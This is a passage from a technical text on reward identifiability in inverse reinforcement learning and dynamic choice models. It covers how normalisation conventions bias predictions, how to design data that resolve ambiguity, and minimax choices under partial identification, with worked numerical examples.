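According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki found in 2014 that such conventions are harmless for predicting the effect of a known addition to profits. They cause important biases when the dynamics or the discount factor changes. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give the exact condition for an unrestricted reward. If $T_J$ is the transition matrix of a reference action, predictions survive the change only if the matrix

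$$(I-\gamma T_a)(I-\gamma T_J)^{-1}$$

is the same before and after it for every other action $a$. Few changes of practical interest meet this condition. Restricting the form of the reward can make more predictions possible, provided the restriction is correct.

Their study of US farmland shows how much a convention can matter. One model set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, as an earlier study had done. Another estimated those costs using land resale prices, and this evidence rejected the assumption that they were zero. Both models predicted the same long-run response of planting to crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, such as a fertiliser tax would cause.

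Under Gao's general rule, a prediction is independent of the convention only if it is the same at every equivalent parameter setting. Percentage changes often depend on the convention. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in kelvins. If the data determine a reward only up to a constant, "20% more reward" is equally arbitrary. An analyst can refit under two or three conventions and discard any prediction that changes, but getting the same prediction under those few does not prove that it would be the same under all of them.

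### Collecting data that remove the null vector

If the missing combination matters, collecting new data is usually the best remedy. Let $\alpha$ be a null vector of the existing comparisons. A proposed comparison with feature differences $x$ raises the rank only if $\alpha \cdot x$ is not zero. To see how much the comparison would help, the analyst can add its expected information, $m\,p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$ for $m$ choices, to the existing Fisher information and find the smallest eigenvalue of the total.

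The table scores four proposals for the length-and-detail example, each with 1,000 new choices. The calculation assumes weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

| Proposed pair | Rank | Smallest eigenvalue | Standard error of $w_L - w_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point longer, one point more detailed | 2 | 0 | No estimate |
| One point longer, 0.9 points more detailed | 3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| One point longer, equally detailed | 3 | 110 | 0.13 |
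| One point longer, one point less detailed | 3 | 404 | 0.06 |

The rank test would rate the last three proposals equally, even though the 0.9-point design is nearly redundant. The scores also depend on a guess about the split that the analyst wants to measure. If the true weights were 1, 5 and −4, the log-odds for the last pair would be 9 and its 1,000 choices would add almost no information. It is therefore sensible to collect a small batch of choices, update the guess and score the proposals again.

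The same method can score new environments. With the file system working, the help-desk assistant's null vector was $(0,1)$. At zero weights, a completely broken system adds curvature of 0.25 in that direction, while one that fails 10% of the time adds only 0.0025, so it would take 100 times as many observations to learn as much. In both cases, the assistant has to know how often the system fails.

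A different type of data can also help. In the three-visit bird study, recaptures determine only the product $\phi_2p_3$ of the last survival and detection probabilities. If people also report dead marked birds, and the chance $\lambda$ of finding and reporting a bird that has died is the same every year, the reports determine $(1-\phi_1)\lambda$ and $(1-\phi_2)\lambda$. Recaptures already give $\phi_1$, so the first quantity gives $\lambda$, and the second then gives $\phi_2$. For example, if $\phi_1$ is 0.5 and people report 3% of the birds released on the first visit as dead within a year, $\lambda$ is 0.06. If they report 2.4% of those released on the second visit, $1-\phi_2$ is 0.4, so $\phi_2$ is 0.6. If $\phi_2p_3$ is 0.54, $p_3$ is then 0.9.

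This works because both years share one reporting rate. With a separate rate for each year, the model would have six parameters and rank 5, and $\phi_2$ still could not be separated from $p_3$. Shared quality thresholds likewise make separation possible in reward models with a learned noise level.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how to choose environments for a perfectly rational agent whose reward depends only on the state. It distinguishes ambiguity about the reward's scale and additive constant, which no experiment can remove, from ambiguity that better experiments can resolve. If the experimenter can impose any dynamics, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

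One method first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Each environment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. A binary search over the odds of each gamble locates that state's reward. For 100 states, about 20 environments would determine every reward to within 1% of the range between the lowest and highest rewards.

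Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also consider choosing from a fixed set of environments. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of rewards that still fit the observed behaviour. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy to guarantee nearly the same reduction.

They tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 maze in which the experimenter could place walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell averaged 0.27 for the greedy method and 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The lowest error from a single maze was above 5. These figures come from simulations in which the experimenter saw the agent's complete, optimal policy. A real agent that makes mistakes would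 need more observation in each maze.

### Acting under every remaining reward

When suitable data are unavailable, the analyst can still report a range for each prediction and add assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for economic models. In the length-and-detail example, the system might choose between two equally accurate drafts, one compact and one padded, where the padded draft is one point longer and one point less detailed. Without further assumptions, the chance that it picks the padded draft could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. If neither weight is negative and they sum to 1, the chance is between 27% and 73%. If detail also matters at least as much as length, the upper limit falls to 50%.

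When somebody has to act, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action whose worst result is least bad. For every reward $r$ that still fits the data and every possible action $x$, let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from taking $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The robust choice solves

$$\min_x\,\max_r\,L(r,x).$$

Suppose a developer must pick one of three equally accurate drafts. The reward weights are again non-negative and sum to 1. The loss is how far the chosen draft's reward falls below the best draft's.

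| Draft | Length | Detail | Possible reward | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 3 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Compact | 1 | 3 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The balanced draft is the robust choice. However, if the true weights are 0.8 on length and 0.2 on detail, the padded draft has a reward of 2.6, which is 0.6 more than the balanced draft. The method also needs limits on the weights, because without them the possible shortfall is infinite for every draft.

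Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm only estimates how much more an agent values one policy than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit the data and returns the midpoint. In their simulation, a person values one driving policy 0.39 more than another. Six pieces of feedback narrowed the difference to between −0.62 and 1.02, so the algorithm returned 0.2, with a guarantee that the error was at most 0.82. An arbitrary reward that fitted the same feedback could have been wrong by 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback did not show which policy the person preferred.

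The guarantee also requires the true reward to be among those considered, and it may not be if the feedback is wrong or the analyst has misunderstood it. The number of recorded runs needed for the guarantee can grow with the fifth power of the number of steps in the task, and halving the permitted estimation error roughly quadruples the number of runs. More runs make the estimated limits of the range more accurate, but only feedback that rules out some of the remaining rewards can narrow the range.
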